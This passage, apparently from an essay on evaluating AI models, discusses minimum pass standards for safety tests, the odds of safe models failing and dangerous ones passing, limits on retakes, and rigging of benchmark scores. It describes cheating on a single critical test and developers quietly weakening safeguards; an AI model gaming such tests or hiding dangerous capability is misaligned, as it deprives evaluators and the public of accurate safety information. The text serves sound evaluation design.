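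A longer test reduces both errors. If a model must refuse at least 822 of 1,000 prompts to pass, the 80 percent model has the same small chance of passing, while the 85 percent model passes more than 99 percent of the time. The safety margin in the EU chapter serves a similar purpose, but it must also cover doubts that more prompts can't remove, such as whether the testers tried hard enough to get dangerous answers.

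### Safe models that fail by chance

Several critical tests together can exclude many safe models. If ten independent tests each wrongly fail 5 percent of safe models, about 40 percent of them will fail at least one test (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

Independence brings the total close to the worst case. If all ten tests wrongly failed the same models, they would reject only 5 percent of safe models in total. For tests of related hazards, the total is probably somewhere in between. To keep it at 5 percent when the tests are independent, each test could wrongly fail only about 0.5 percent of safe models.

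Letting a model retake a failed test also helps. If a second failure is independent of the first, each test wrongly excludes 0.25 percent of safe models, and ten tests exclude about 2.5 percent. But retakes help dangerous models too. A dangerous model with a 20 percent chance of passing a test by luck has a 36 percent chance of passing at least once in two attempts and an 89 percent chance in ten. The evaluator therefore needs to limit the number of attempts in advance and count a developer's private attempts toward that limit.

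The simplest remedy is to treat fewer tests as critical. For most benchmarks, a failure isn't reason enough to block a release, so an evaluator can leave those benchmarks for the ranking stage.

### Dangerous models that pass

A minimum standard can exclude a dangerous model only if its tests detect the danger. If the biology test contains only blunt requests, a model may refuse them all and still help someone who asks more cleverly. That model would pass, and the voting rule could then rank it first.

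The standard also increases the reward for cheating on one test. In the rigging study described earlier, the typical model needed false scores on at least 12 tests to reach first place. A model that does well on every test except one critical one needs only one false score to meet a minimum standard.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of developers' safety practices and warns that these could turn into "a checkbox exercise". It says auditors should choose their own measures instead of checking the ones a company has selected, and should protect the criteria against gaming. It also recommends that audit findings lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. For a critical test, this would mean rerunning it after a change to the safeguards, such as the one that lowered Grok 4.7's refusal score within about a month.

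Requiring a model to pass two tests for the same hazard instead of one makes it less likely to pass through luck or dishonesty, but also gives a safe model another chance to fail by mistake. Whether the second test is worth adding depends on how severe the harm is. Wrongly excluding a safe model may cost its developer a few weeks of sales, while people could die if a model that helps with biological weapons is wrongly passed.

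### When every model fails

A minimum standard may rule out every model. That result is useful for a release decision, and no tournament solution can produce it, because a tournament solution always selects at least one model. If every model fails, a buyer can go without one, or use a failing model only where the hazard can't arise.

Basing the standard on existing defences doesn't guarantee that any model will pass, because the defences may come from different developers. Company safety frameworks have a similar problem. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best practice from 12 such frameworks on every criterion would score 54 percent, while the best actual company scored 34 percent.

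The greater danger is that evaluators will lower the pass mark so that some model can win. They can make this harder by setting the marks before they see any scores and publishing a reason for every later change. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification.

An evaluator who needs to order the failing models, for example to decide which safeguards to repair first, can rank them in a separate list by how far they fall below the pass mark. The main ranking should stay empty until a model passes.
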